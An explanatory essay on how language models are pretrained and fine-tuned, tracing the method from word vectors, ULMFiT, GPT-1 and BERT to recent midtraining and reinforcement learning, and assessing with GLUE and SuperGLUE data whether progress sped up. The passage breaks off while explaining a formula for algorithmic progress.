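# Pretraining, fine-tuning and the predictability of language models

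## What are pretraining and fine-tuning, and what would it mean to predict their results?

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to each possible continuation. The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are neural networks with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, and developers train them in stages. During pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage, the network learns to predict text from a very large corpus. During fine-tuning, developers train the same network further on a much smaller set of examples to suit it to a task or a kind of behaviour. Before about 2018, most researchers trained a new model for each task. *Making the Most of your Model* (Yoshida, 2023) describes how, within five years, almost everyone came to start from a pretrained one.

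Pretraining accounts for most of the expense, and developers have to pay for it before they can see what the finished model does. They therefore use small trial runs to estimate the results of a large one. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team's report on six models from the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes choosing learning rates and the mixture of training text this way. The method works only if results from small runs carry over to large ones, and researchers disagree about how reliably they do.

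### Predicting the next token

Language models process text as tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary. A token can be a common word, a fragment of a rarer one, or a punctuation mark. Five of the six K2-Horizon models have a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens. The smallest, meant for phones, has only 64,256, so it needs more tokens to represent the same text.

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) introduces the prediction task with the unfinished sentence "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully ...". A reader would expect "blue", "green" or "clear", but not "refrigerator". In pretraining, the network computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary at each position in a passage. The training procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Because the text already contains the right answers, nobody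 has to label it, so developers can train on trillions of tokens.

Most current language models use some version of the transformer, a network design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. Its central operation, attention, starts by computing three lists of numbers for each token, called a query, a key and a value. The network multiplies the token's query with each token's key, converts the results into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted sum of the values. In symbols, this is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where d is the length of a key. The network can therefore use a noun directly when it processes a pronoun two hundred tokens later. In a language model, a mask blocks later positions so that each prediction depends only on the tokens before it. The recurrent networks that preceded transformers processed text one token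 at a time, because each step needed the result of the previous one. An attention layer handles all positions in a fixed number of sequential steps, so chips that do many calculations at once can process every position of a long passage simultaneously during training.

### Loss, perplexity and benchmark scores

The pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text kept out of its training data. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct next token:

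loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(correct token | preceding tokens)

Suppose a model gives the three correct next tokens in a short passage probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The negative natural logarithms are 0.693, 1.386 and 0.223, and their mean, the loss, is about 0.77 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The token with probability 0.25 contributes 60 per cent of the total because the negative logarithm rises steeply as probability falls. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here about 2.15, which means the model's average uncertainty was equal to that of a choice among 2.15 equally likely tokens. Some authors use base-2 logarithms and measure the loss in bits. Lascarides's lecture notes from the University of Edinburgh work through an example in which a loss of 6 bits gives a perplexity of 64.

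A lower loss is better, but losses can be compared only on the same text. Lascarides asks students whether a loss of 5.2 is good and answers that there is no way to tell, since some writing is more predictable than other writing. The loss also depends on the choice of vocabulary, because it is averaged over tokens.

Nobody can tell from a loss of 0.77 whether a model can solve an equation, so developers test such abilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a scoring rule. Every benchmark has a chance level, the score that guessing would earn. It is 25 per cent on MMLU, a test of four-option multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, and close to zero on AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

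Scores at chance level are hard to interpret. In *It's All Training* (2026), researchers from the company Pleias and several universities trained two models of 600 million parameters, one on English Wikipedia and one on educational PDF files. Neither model produced valid multiple-choice answers. After further training that included some 40,000 practice questions in the right format, they scored 24.0 and 25.6 per cent on MMLU. The format had been part of the problem, but learning it did not raise their scores above chance.

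This makes it hard to use small models to plan a large one. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) partly solves the problem by taking the negative log-probability that a small model assigns to the correct answer and dividing it by the answer's length in bytes. This measure can improve while the benchmark score is still flat.

### From base model to assistant

Olmo 3 is a good running example because the Allen Institute for AI released the data, code and intermediate versions from every stage of its training. The larger of its two sizes has 32 billion parameters.

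Pretraining used 5.5 trillion tokens. About three quarters of the mixture was web pages, 14 per cent was academic PDFs and 7 per cent was computer code. Pretraining produces a base model, which the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as generally not yet suited to practical use. A base model continues text, so when given a question, it may answer or it may write more questions, as if continuing a worksheet.

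Many developers now add a middle stage, midtraining, which keeps the next-token objective but changes the mix of training data. The Olmo team ran this stage twice in parallel, each time on 100 billion tokens with much more mathematics, code and question-answering, and averaged the resulting weights. The model's average score on a group of mathematics benchmarks rose from 48.4 to 69.7. Training on another 100 billion tokens, a mixture of long documents and midtraining data, enabled the model to handle longer inputs but lowered its mathematics average to 61.4. Developers usually count all these stages as part of building the base model, as *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) does.

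Post-training covers everything done to the weights after that, and in Olmo 3 it had three steps.

The team began with supervised fine-tuning, which continues next-token training on demonstrations of the wanted behaviour. For the Olmo 3 Think version, the demonstrations were about 2.25 million prompts with responses, many of them long worked solutions that other language models had written.

Next came training on preferences. In the classic form, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, people compare pairs of answers and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they prefer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model towards answers with a high predicted reward, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Production teams usually repeat this process, revising the comparisons and the reward model. Direct preference optimization,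 which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) presents as the one-stage alternative, trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a reward model. Ettinger and colleagues used this method with 200,000 prompts, taking the better answer from a strong model and the worse one from a much weaker model. Surprisingly, they report that further fine-tuning on the strong model's answers alone made Olmo worse, while training on the contrast between strong and weak answers made it better.

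The last step was reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check, such as the result of a sum or code that must pass tests. For open-ended chat, another model graded the answers. The model writes a group of attempts at each problem, and the update makes those that scored above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. If every attempt gets the same reward, the Olmo procedure discards the group, since there is nothing to learn from it. This is why *What Broke & Why* (2026) warns that this kind of training cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes.

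The table gives scores for the 32-billion-parameter model after each step. The last column gives its scores after the team extended the same reinforcement learning run to three times its original length.

| Benchmark | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning, 750 steps | Reinforcement learning, 2,300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
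| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| MMLU (exam knowledge) | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 |
| PopQA (recall of facts) | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat quality) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

The gains were very uneven. Instruction-following scores nearly doubled, exam knowledge hardly changed, and chat quality rose by nine points and then fell back to where it started. Building the base model took over 90 per cent of the project's compute, measured in arithmetic operations. It also took about 47 days, compared with nine for the original post-training. The total cost was about $2.75 million, assuming a price of $2 an hour for each chip.

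Other teams reorder the stages or drop them. The K2 Team began post-training its largest K2-Horizon model, which has 375 billion parameters, with reinforcement learning. It trained five specialist models for search, tool use and other domains, merged their weights into one model, and then used supervised fine-tuning to address the remaining gaps. *It's All Training* drops the stages and trains models on a single synthetic corpus, derived from Wikipedia articles, that includes instructions and reasoning. These models are mostly small, and the 600-million-parameter one scored 4.7 points lower than a comparable conventional model on multiple-choice tests, though it was trained on far less text. Commercial developers disclose much less. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 states in one sentence that pretraining was followed by post-training and fine-tuning to make the model an assistant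 that behaves according to the company's published constitution.

All these stages change the model's weights, whereas prompting changes only the text that the model reads. A user can put instructions or a few solved examples before a question, but their effect disappears when they are removed. Yoshida, for instance, measured how well an unmodified GPT-2 sorted reviews and news items when the prompt contained a few labelled examples. Elicitation means using prompting or light further training to bring out something a base model can already do or nearly do. A benchmark score therefore depends on both the model and how it is tested. Ettinger and colleagues cut all models off at about 32,000 tokens and note that some would probably have scored higher with more room.

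### Four things to predict, and three ways of predicting them

Whether a model's results can be predicted depends on which results they are and how far the prediction goes beyond the evidence.

The pretraining loss is the easiest result to predict. It is a single number that training directly reduces, and developers can estimate it for a larger model by fitting a formula, called a scaling law, to the losses of small models.

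Developers and buyers care more about benchmark scores. Forecasting these requires an extra step, which is to estimate how accurately a model will answer questions from how well it predicts text. The K2 Team used such forecasts to choose its training text. It compared mixtures by their predicted scores at full scale rather than by the scores of small models, and as a result chose a mixture with more web text.

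The effect of a later training stage depends on the base model as well as on the method. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) cites an experiment in which the same reinforcement learning recipe brought strong gains in reasoning on a Qwen base model and failed entirely on a Llama one. The guide attributes the difference to midtraining data rather than to size or architecture. Ettinger and colleagues say the theory of post-training is less developed, so they ran each step several times with different settings and kept the best result.

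Finally, one might want to predict which new abilities a model will have. Forecasting an IFBench score is possible only because that benchmark already exists. If nobody has thought to test an ability, the forecaster must identify the ability as well as predict its level, and may have no earlier measurements to extrapolate from.

A prediction can interpolate between measured cases or extrapolate beyond them. The K2-Horizon models with 3.7, 7 and 32 billion parameters were pretrained on the same 22 trillion tokens with the same recipe. Estimating the loss of a 15-billion-parameter model built the same way would be interpolation, since its size falls between measured cases. Estimating it for 100 billion parameters would be extrapolation, which assumes that the pattern continues past the last measured point. Developers usually need to extrapolate. The Olmo team, for example, worked out its recipe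 on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer and then applied it to its 32-billion-parameter model.

Forecasts by calendar date predict what the best models will be able to do in, say, two years, regardless of who builds them or how. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic compared the model's score on a composite capability index with the historical trend and found that it departed from the trend about as much as the preceding frontier model had. The company took this as evidence that AI was not yet speeding up its own development in a compounding way. A trend over time includes the effects of larger budgets, better data and new methods, so it can change for reasons that no experiment with a fixed training recipe would reveal.

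## How did pretraining followed by fine-tuning become the standard way to build language models?

In the early 2010s, a researcher who wanted a program to sort film reviews would typically train a model from scratch on labelled reviews, then start again with a new model for the next task. Howard and Ruder (2018), in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, note that neural networks built this way needed large labelled datasets and took days to train. Computer vision researchers already had a less demanding method. They trained one network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and then fine-tuned it for each new task. Howard and Ruder write that most language researchers thought fine-tuning unhelpful, and cite a 2016 study in which it failed to carry over between unrelated tasks.

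Language researchers did reuse word vectors, which are lists of numbers learned from unlabelled text. Words used in similar contexts have similar vectors. These vectors fill only the first layer of a network, and each word has the same vector in every sentence. Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018), in *Deep contextualized word representations*, illustrate the problem with "play". In GloVe, a widely used set of vectors, its nearest neighbours include "game", "played", "football" and "multiplayer", none of which relates to the theatre.

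### Pretraining the whole network

Dai and Le (2015), in *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning*, pretrained all the layers of an LSTM, a kind of recurrent network designed to retain information over long passages. They tried two pretraining tasks. One was predicting the next word, and the other was autoencoding, in which the network compresses a document into a single vector and reproduces the document from it. They then used the resulting weights as the starting point for a classifier, which they trained on labelled examples.

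Dai and Le tested pretraining on an LSTM that classified film reviews from IMDB. With random starting weights, the LSTM misclassified 13.50 per cent of the test set. Starting from word vectors cut the error to 10.00 per cent, pretraining on next-word prediction cut it to 7.64 per cent (the paper's text gives 8.98), and pretraining as an autoencoder cut it to 7.24 per cent, slightly better than the previous record of 7.42. Part of this gain came from making the network easier to train. Without pretraining, training broke down when Dai and Le enlarged the LSTM, but such changes hardly affected the pretrained version.

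Their experiment on Rotten Tomatoes, a set of 10,662 single-sentence reviews, shows more clearly how much the extra text helped. The error was 20.3 per cent whether or not they pretrained the model by autoencoding the dataset's own sentences. It fell to 16.7 per cent when they also pretrained on 7.9 million Amazon film reviews.

Peters and colleagues took a more cautious route in early 2018. Their system, ELMo, consists of two linked LSTM language models, one predicting the next word and the other the previous word, trained on about 30 million sentences. For each word in a sentence, it supplies a weighted sum of the outputs of its layers:

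ELMo = γ × Σ sⱼhⱼ

Here hⱼ is the output of layer j for that word, the weights sⱼ add up to one, and γ scales the result. An existing task-specific system takes this vector as an extra input and learns its own s and γ, while the language models' weights stay frozen. The vector for "play" now depends on whether the sentence is about baseball or Broadway.

Adding ELMo produced record results on all six tasks that Peters and colleagues tried. It also reduced the need for labelled data. In identifying who did what to whom in a sentence, a system with ELMo trained on 1 per cent of the training set did about as well as the same system without ELMo trained on 10 per cent. But researchers still had to design a network for each task and train it from scratch.

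Howard and Ruder's method, ULMFiT, removed that requirement by using the same three-layer LSTM for every task. They trained it in three stages:

1. They pretrained it to predict the next word on 103 million words of Wikipedia.
2. They continued the same training on text from the target task, such as film reviews, ignoring the labels.
3. They added two small layers and trained the result as a classifier on the labelled examples.

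The main danger was catastrophic forgetting, in which fine-tuning erases what the network learned in pretraining. Howard and Ruder took three precautions. They gave each layer a learning rate 2.6 times smaller than the layer above, raised the overall rate briefly before lowering it slowly, and unfroze the layers one at a time from the top. In the third stage, ordinary fine-tuning of the whole network gave an error of 6.87 per cent on IMDB validation reviews, while fine-tuning with all three precautions gave 5.00 per cent. This suggests that earlier failures had much to do with technique.

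With 100 labelled reviews, ULMFiT matched a model trained from scratch on ten times as many. When it could also learn from 50,000 unlabelled reviews, it matched one trained on a hundred times as many. The Wikipedia stage helped more on smaller datasets. Omitting it nearly doubled the error on a set of 5,500 questions, from 5.69 to 10.67 per cent, but raised the error on 120,000 news articles only from 5.38 to 5.52 per cent. On IMDB, skipping the second stage did more harm than skipping the Wikipedia stage.

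### GPT-1 and BERT

Later in 2018, OpenAI combined this approach with the transformer. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer, now known as GPT-1, to predict the next token in more than 7,000 unpublished books. They chose books for their long stretches of continuous text. The corpus used to train ELMo was about as large, but its sentences were shuffled.

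They rewrote the tasks as sequences of tokens to avoid designing a new network for each one. For entailment, where the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, the input was the first sentence, a separator token and the second sentence. For similarity, the two sentences have no natural order, so the model processed them in both orders and added the results. For multiple-choice questions, it processed the passage and question once with each candidate answer and compared the scores. Fine-tuning added only an output layer and vectors for the separator tokens, and three passes through the labelled data were usually enough.

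GPT-1 set records on 9 of 12 datasets. Its accuracy at choosing the right ending for a short story was 86.5 per cent, up from 77.6. It did worse than an earlier system on RTE, an entailment dataset with only 2,490 examples. Radford and colleagues then removed one ingredient at a time:

| Version | Average of 8 tasks | Judging grammar (CoLA) | Rating similarity (STS-B) | Entailment, large dataset (MNLI) | Entailment, small dataset (RTE) |
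|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 74.7 | 45.4 | 82.0 | 81.8 | 56.0 |
| No pretraining | 59.9 | 18.9 | 30.9 | 75.7 | 53.8 |
| LSTM in place of the transformer | 69.1 | 30.3 | 71.8 | 73.7 | 54.6 |
| No next-token prediction during fine-tuning | 75.0 | 47.9 | 83.2 | 81.1 | 54.4 |

Removing pretraining lowered the average score by 14.8 points, while replacing the transformer with a single-layer LSTM lowered it by 5.6. These averages exaggerate the difference, because two thirds of the loss without pretraining came from two tasks, CoLA and STS-B. On the other six, the loss averaged 6.7 points. On MNLI, which has nearly 400,000 labelled examples, replacing the transformer lowered the score more than removing pretraining did. However, a single-layer LSTM is a weak baseline to compare with a 12-layer transformer.

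Radford and colleagues also tried the pretrained model without any fine-tuning. To classify a review, for example, they added "very" to the end and checked whether the model gave "positive" or "negative" a higher probability. Performance on several tasks improved steadily as pretraining went on. They suggested that a model learns to do such tasks because doing them helps it predict text.

In October, Devlin, Chang and colleagues at Google (2018) objected in *BERT* that next-token prediction limits each position to the words on its left, although the words on the right often matter just as much for understanding a sentence. They selected 15 per cent of the tokens at random and trained a transformer to recover them from the context on both sides. The marker for a hidden token never appears in fine-tuning, so they used it for only 80 per cent of the selected tokens, replaced 10 per cent with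 random tokens and left 10 per cent unchanged. The model also learned to tell whether one passage had followed another in the original document.

BERT needed one small new output layer for each downstream task. To find the answer to a question in a passage, for instance, it added just two vectors, one to score each token as the start of the answer and one to score it as the end.

On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks including those in the table above, the smaller BERT averaged 79.6 and the larger one 82.1. GPT-1, which was the same size as the smaller BERT, scored 75.1, and a system using ELMo scored 71.0. But BERT also had four times as much training text as GPT-1, so Devlin and colleagues retrained the smaller model on the same data with left-to-right prediction. They compared it with a masked model, training both without the passage-order task. The left-to-right model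 scored 77.8 on finding answers in a passage, compared with 87.9 for the masked model. On film-review sentiment, the scores were 92.1 and 92.6. Context from the right therefore helped much more on some tasks than on others.

Two more of their experiments help show what pretraining and fine-tuning each contributed. Increasing the model from 3 layers to 24, and making the layers wider, raised accuracy at recognising paraphrases from 79.8 to 87.8 per cent. That dataset had only 3,600 labelled examples, so a large network could evidently do well with very little labelled data after enough pretraining. Fine-tuning the pretrained weights made little difference on a task that involves labelling names of people and places. A new LSTM trained on top of a frozen BERT scored 96.1, and fine-tuning the whole of BERT scored 96.4. At least on this task, the advantage of fine-tuning was mostly convenience,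 since it made the additional network unnecessary.

### T5's comparison of the alternatives

By 2019 the method had many variants, which differed in too many ways to compare. Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, set up a common test at Google by turning every task into text input and text output, so that even the output layer was the same for all tasks. An input might begin "translate English to German:", and the model could answer an entailment question by writing the word "entailment".

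They started with a standard T5 model, which had 220 million parameters and was pretrained on 34 billion tokens of web text, and changed one thing at a time. They trained the standard model ten times to see how much scores varied by chance. The standard deviation on GLUE was about 0.2 points, so most of the differences below are real.

| Training | GLUE | Answering questions (SQuAD) | English–French translation |
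|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, then fine-tuning all weights | 83.3 | 80.9 | 39.8 |
| No pretraining | 66.2 | 50.3 | 39.8 |
| Pretraining, then unfreezing layers gradually | 82.5 | 79.2 | 39.0 |
| Training on unlabelled text and all tasks together, without fine-tuning | 81.4 | 79.8 | 36.3 |
| The same mixture, then fine-tuning | 83.1 | 80.3 | 39.8 |
| Labelled tasks only, then fine-tuning | 79.9 | 77.4 | 40.1 |

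Pretraining greatly improved question answering but made no difference to French translation, which already had a very large labelled dataset. Unfreezing the layers gradually, as ULMFiT did, slightly lowered scores this time. Most surprisingly, pretraining on labelled tasks alone recovered about four fifths of the gain on GLUE (last row). Much of the benefit therefore did not depend on unlabelled text, though it did require a lot of labelled data, including GLUE's own.

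Raffel and colleagues then trained a model of 11 billion parameters on about a trillion tokens. It set records on 18 of 24 tasks, but on none of the translation tasks. They considered its size the most important factor. For this final version they mixed labelled tasks into the pretraining data, so pretraining and fine-tuning were already not fully separate.

### Why the method won

Labelled examples cost money, while unlabelled text from the web is almost free. Raffel and colleagues reported that Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, produced about 20 terabytes of extracted text a month. Much of it was menus, error messages and duplicates, but one month's crawl still left 750 gigabytes after cleaning. The quantity mattered because training on the same text too many times makes a model worse. Repeating a smaller dataset 64 times during pretraining did little harm, but repeating a tiny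 one 4,096 times cut the GLUE score from 83.3 to 76.3.

Sharing pretrained models also saved computation. Pretraining the larger BERT model took four days on 64 of Google's TPU chips, but anyone starting from the finished model could reproduce any of the BERT paper's fine-tuning results in at most an hour on a single Cloud TPU. The ELMo, ULMFiT, BERT and T5 teams all released their pretrained models, so other researchers could skip pretraining. A better pretrained model then improved many applications at once.

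Transformers made it practical to keep enlarging that shared model. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that a recurrent network's training time grows in proportion to the length of the text, however many processors are available. Transformers avoid this, and Vaswani and colleagues had already found that they took less time to train for translation. But attention compares every pair of positions, so doubling the length of a passage quadruples the computation needed for that step. To save time, Devlin and colleagues ran 90 per cent of BERT's pretraining on passages of 128 tokens and the rest on passages of 512.

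### Prompts, then instructions

Fine-tuning still required labelled examples for every task and produced a separate copy of the model each time. OpenAI's *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) presented GPT-3, which did its tasks from prompts, without fine-tuning. It had 175 billion parameters, about 500 times as many as the larger version of BERT. With few-shot prompting, in which the prompt includes a few solved examples, GPT-3 sometimes came close to the best fine-tuned systems, though it still struggled on some datasets.

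GPT-3 went back to left-to-right prediction, despite BERT's advantage in 2018. Raffel and colleagues had pointed out that BERT's design suits classifying a text or finding an answer in it, but not tasks such as translation, which require writing new text. A model that receives any task as a prompt also has to write its answers.

Predicting web text is different from doing what a user asks, so OpenAI soon returned to fine-tuning, this time to make its models follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned with human demonstrations and then with reinforcement learning on human preferences. Many of the prompts came from people using earlier versions of the model. BERT's users had fine-tuned a separate copy for each task, whereas InstructGPT was meant to follow a broad range of written instructions.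 Human evaluators found its answers more appropriate than GPT-3's, and it followed explicit constraints more reliably. It had the same architecture as GPT-3, so these improvements came from the additional training. ChatGPT and its competitors were also fine-tuned for general behaviour rather than a particular task.

Starting with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, developers also used large-scale reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training two coding models by reinforcement learning that used only rewards a program can check.

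### The stages in 2025 and 2026

Reinforcement learning strengthens what a model already does some of the time, so developers began to prepare their models for it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes this preparation as the purpose of midtraining, which typically uses 100 to 500 billion tokens. According to the guide, midtraining is meant to instil habits such as checking one's work and backtracking, rather than teach new knowledge.

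Some evidence suggests that midtraining accounts for much of the change between a pretrained model and a finished one. *ReMiT* (2026) compared the probabilities that models from different stages assigned to the same tokens, and found that a model after reinforcement learning was much closer to the midtrained model than to the pretrained one. Some of this similarity is unavoidable, since reinforcement learning began from weights that midtraining had already changed.

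*Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) provides a more direct test. It describes midtraining two of Nvidia's Nemotron models, the smaller on 500 billion tokens and the larger on 280 billion. The material was software-related, including whole code repositories, commit histories and build logs, in passages of up to 256,000 tokens. Versions with and without midtraining then went through identical supervised fine-tuning. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, midtraining raised the smaller model's score from 60.7 to 64.5 and the larger one's from 72.9 to 74.3, which are modest gains for that much training. On DeepSWE, a harder test with longer tasks, the larger model improved from 11.7 to 15.7.

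Laboratories differ on whether midtraining is part of building the base model. The Olmo 3 team counted it as part of that stage, while the Laguna team placed long-document training in pretraining but counted midtraining as the first step of post-training. The difference is partly in content, since Laguna's midtraining used about 60 billion tokens of instructions, conversations, worked reasoning and coding tasks, which other teams might save for supervised fine-tuning. A claim that an ability "came from post-training" can therefore mean different things in different reports.

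Most developers still train a model to predict general text first and then train it for the behaviour they want, but "pretrain, then fine-tune" no longer describes the method well. In 2018, fine-tuning was a short step that took little compute and adapted a finished model to one dataset. Laguna's supervised fine-tuning alone processed about 120 billion tokens, nearly as many as the 137 billion that Raffel and colleagues give for all of BERT's pretraining, and reinforcement learning came after that.

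The stages have also become harder to design separately. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) treats pretraining, midtraining and post-training as a single problem, in which the best choice for each stage is the one that gives the best final model. ReMiT uses a model that has already been through reinforcement learning, a later stage, to determine which tokens should count most in midtraining. The Nemotron experiments show why developers might plan this way. The base models' test results did not reliably predict their performance after post-training, so the researchers judged each midtraining recipe by testing the model after a short, fixed round of fine-tuning.

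## Did the new method speed up progress or only continue earlier trends?

The claim that pretraining sped up progress can mean that test scores jumped in 2018, that they rose faster from then on, or that the results surprised people who knew the field. Any of these can be true without the others. For example, scores can jump once without rising faster afterward, and a steady trend can surprise people who were not following it.

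The size of a jump depends on how fast things were improving before it, so AI Impacts measures jumps in years of earlier progress. AI Impacts is a research group that studies the history of technology for guidance about AI. Its report *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) extends the earlier trend as a straight line or an exponential curve and works out how many years of progress at the old rate happened at once. It counts ten years or more as a discontinuity and a hundred or more as a large one. Explosives, for instance, took about a thousand years to go from half to twice the power of TNT, and the first nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times its power. Grace calls a discontinuity robust if it falls clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend. About a third of the 38 trends studied had a large, robust discontinuity, though AI Impacts had chosen many of the trends because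 someone suspected a jump. Neither of the two AI trends had a substantial discontinuity. AlexNet, the network that set a record in image recognition in 2012, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend.

### The GLUE and SuperGLUE leaderboards

The best record of what happened in 2018 is GLUE, a benchmark of nine English-language tasks. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) released it in April of that year, shortly before GPT-1 and BERT appeared. They also tested older methods, whose scores give a rough idea of the earlier rate of progress. For those methods, the table gives the year they were introduced.

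| Date | System | GLUE score | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Average of GloVe word vectors | 58.9 | Baseline that ignores word order |
| 2015 | Skip-Thought | 61.3 | One vector for a whole sentence |
| 2017 | InferSent | 63.9 | Sentence vectors learned from labelled data |
| 2018 | GenSen | 66.2 | Sentence vectors learned from several tasks |
| April 2018 | ELMo with attention | 70.0 | Word vectors that depend on context |
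| Mid-2018 | GPT-1 | 72.8 | Fine-tuned transformer |
| October 2018 | BERT | 80.2 | Context from both sides |
| May 2019 | MT-DNN | 83.9 | BERT trained on the tasks jointly |
| July 2019 | XLNet | 88.4 | More text and a new pretraining task |
| July 2019 | RoBERTa | 88.5 | BERT's design with longer training and more text |
| October 2019 | T5 | 90.3 | Much larger model, even more text |

A separate LSTM for each task, the usual approach before pretraining, scored 63.9 on the GLUE benchmark. *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019) estimated human performance at 87.1. On 24 May 2019, the best system was still more than three points below that estimate, but XLNet had passed it by early July.

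The same research group had already prepared a replacement. For *SuperGLUE*, Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) asked other researchers to propose tasks and kept eight that were easy for people but hard for a BERT-based system. Their best baseline scored 71.5, compared with 89.8 for people. Within about five months, Raffel and colleagues reported scores of 84.6 for RoBERTa and 88.9 for T5. T5's score closed 95 per cent of the gap, but the last point took another 14 months. According to *DeBERTa* (2020), Microsoft's model of that name reached 89.9 on 29 December 2020, and a combination of several copies scored 90.3 a week later. The AI Index (2021), an annual survey of the field, suggested that SuperGLUE might also need replacing.

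### A jump of a few years

From word vectors to ELMo, GLUE scores rose by 11.1 points in about four years, or 2.8 points a year. A few months after GPT-1 appeared, BERT beat it by 7.4 points, equal to a little under three years of progress at the earlier rate. ELMo also used pretraining, so it arguably belongs to the new era. Leaving it out lowers the earlier rate to 1.8 points a year, and BERT's lead then equals about four years of progress. Even if ELMo, GPT-1 and BERT count as one advance, the rise from GenSen's 66.2 to BERT's 80.2 equals less than eight years of progress at that rate.

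Scores jumped, but by less than AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. This is not strong evidence against a larger break, because GLUE scores cannot exceed 100, and adding ten years of progress at 2.8 points a year to GPT-1's score would pass that limit. The earlier trend is also short, and Wang and colleagues did not tune their 2018 baselines for each task, so specialised systems of the time could probably have done better.

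Between April 2018 and October 2019, the best GLUE score rose by 20.3 points, or 13.5 a year, nearly five times the earlier rate. Part of the rise came from one task, WNLI, which requires working out what a pronoun refers to. At first no system beat the 65.1 per cent scored by always giving the most common answer. (Devlin and colleagues left WNLI out of their average, which is why they gave BERT 82.1 rather than 80.2.) In 2019 researchers found a way to generate extra training examples for the task, and XLNet scored 90.4 on it. Because GLUE is a simple average of nine tasks, this improvement added 2.8 points to XLNet's overall score. Without those points it would have scored 85.6, below the human baseline.

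Without the WNLI gain, the rate of progress is still about four times the earlier one. But a public leaderboard also attracts effort, and nobody had been trying to raise this particular average before April 2018.

### What the scores measured

A faster rise in scores matters less if models were exploiting flaws in the tests. The comparison with people certainly favored the models. Nangia and Bowman's annotators were crowdworkers who saw 20 practice examples for each task, and the human score came from a majority vote of five. BERT, fine-tuned on 364,000 examples, beat them by more than 12 points on one measure at deciding whether two Quora questions meant the same thing. Nangia and Bowman suspected that the labels followed rules that nobody could infer from brief instructions. People's overall lead over BERT widened from 6.6 points to 10.2 on examples where all five annotators agreed. Fine-tuning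 BERT on no more than 500 examples per task cut its score to 68.5, slightly below that of the ELMo system trained on all the data.

DeBERTa's lead on SuperGLUE was equally fragile. It beat the human score on only three of the eight tasks, and without one of those three, a reading test called MultiRC, people would have been ahead by more than a point. *How not to Lie with a Benchmark* (2021) recalculated the results as a share of the human score and included two diagnostic tests that the official average leaves out, which put DeBERTa at about 99 per cent of the human level. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) questions the human baselines, which different teams collected in different ways, in some cases from only 100 examples per task.

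There is also good evidence that models took shortcuts. Before BERT, Jia and Liang had shown that automatically altering the passages in SQuAD, a reading test, fooled many of the best systems but not people. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, accepts that such findings exposed real overconfidence. He objects to citing them against later models, and compares three generations on the same questions:

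| Model | Year | Original SQuAD | Altered passages, first set | Altered passages, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet | 2017 | 81 | 39 | 50 |
| BERT (smaller version) | 2018 | 87 | 64 | 72 |
| XLNet (smaller version) | 2019 | 89 | 69 | 77 |

Scores rose by 8 points on the original test and by about 30 on the altered ones. If pretrained models had only been better at exploiting quirks of the original, their gains should have been smaller on the altered passages. The improvement was therefore real, but the models were still far from reliable. In 2019, the best systems scored 0.42 on GLUE's separate diagnostic test of logic and grammar, on a scale where people scored 0.80. Average benchmark scores made the models look closer to people than they were. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) notes that researchers had meanwhile come to treat those averages as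 a general marker of progress.

### More compute or better methods?

Models used up GLUE too quickly for it to show whether progress sped up over a decade. Loss on standard texts has a longer history. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected results for about 230 models published between 2012 and 2023 and fitted them with this formula:

loss = (A/N^α) × e^(−a(Y−Y₀)) + (B/D^β) × e^(−b(Y−Y₀))

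N is the number of parameters, D the amount of training data, Y the year of publication and Y₀ a reference year. The other letters, except the mathematical constant e, are constants estimated from the results. The two exponential terms represent improvements in methods. Each year of progress has the same effect on the loss as multiplying N and D by fixed factors, and since training takes about 6ND operations, those factors can be converted into a saving in compute.

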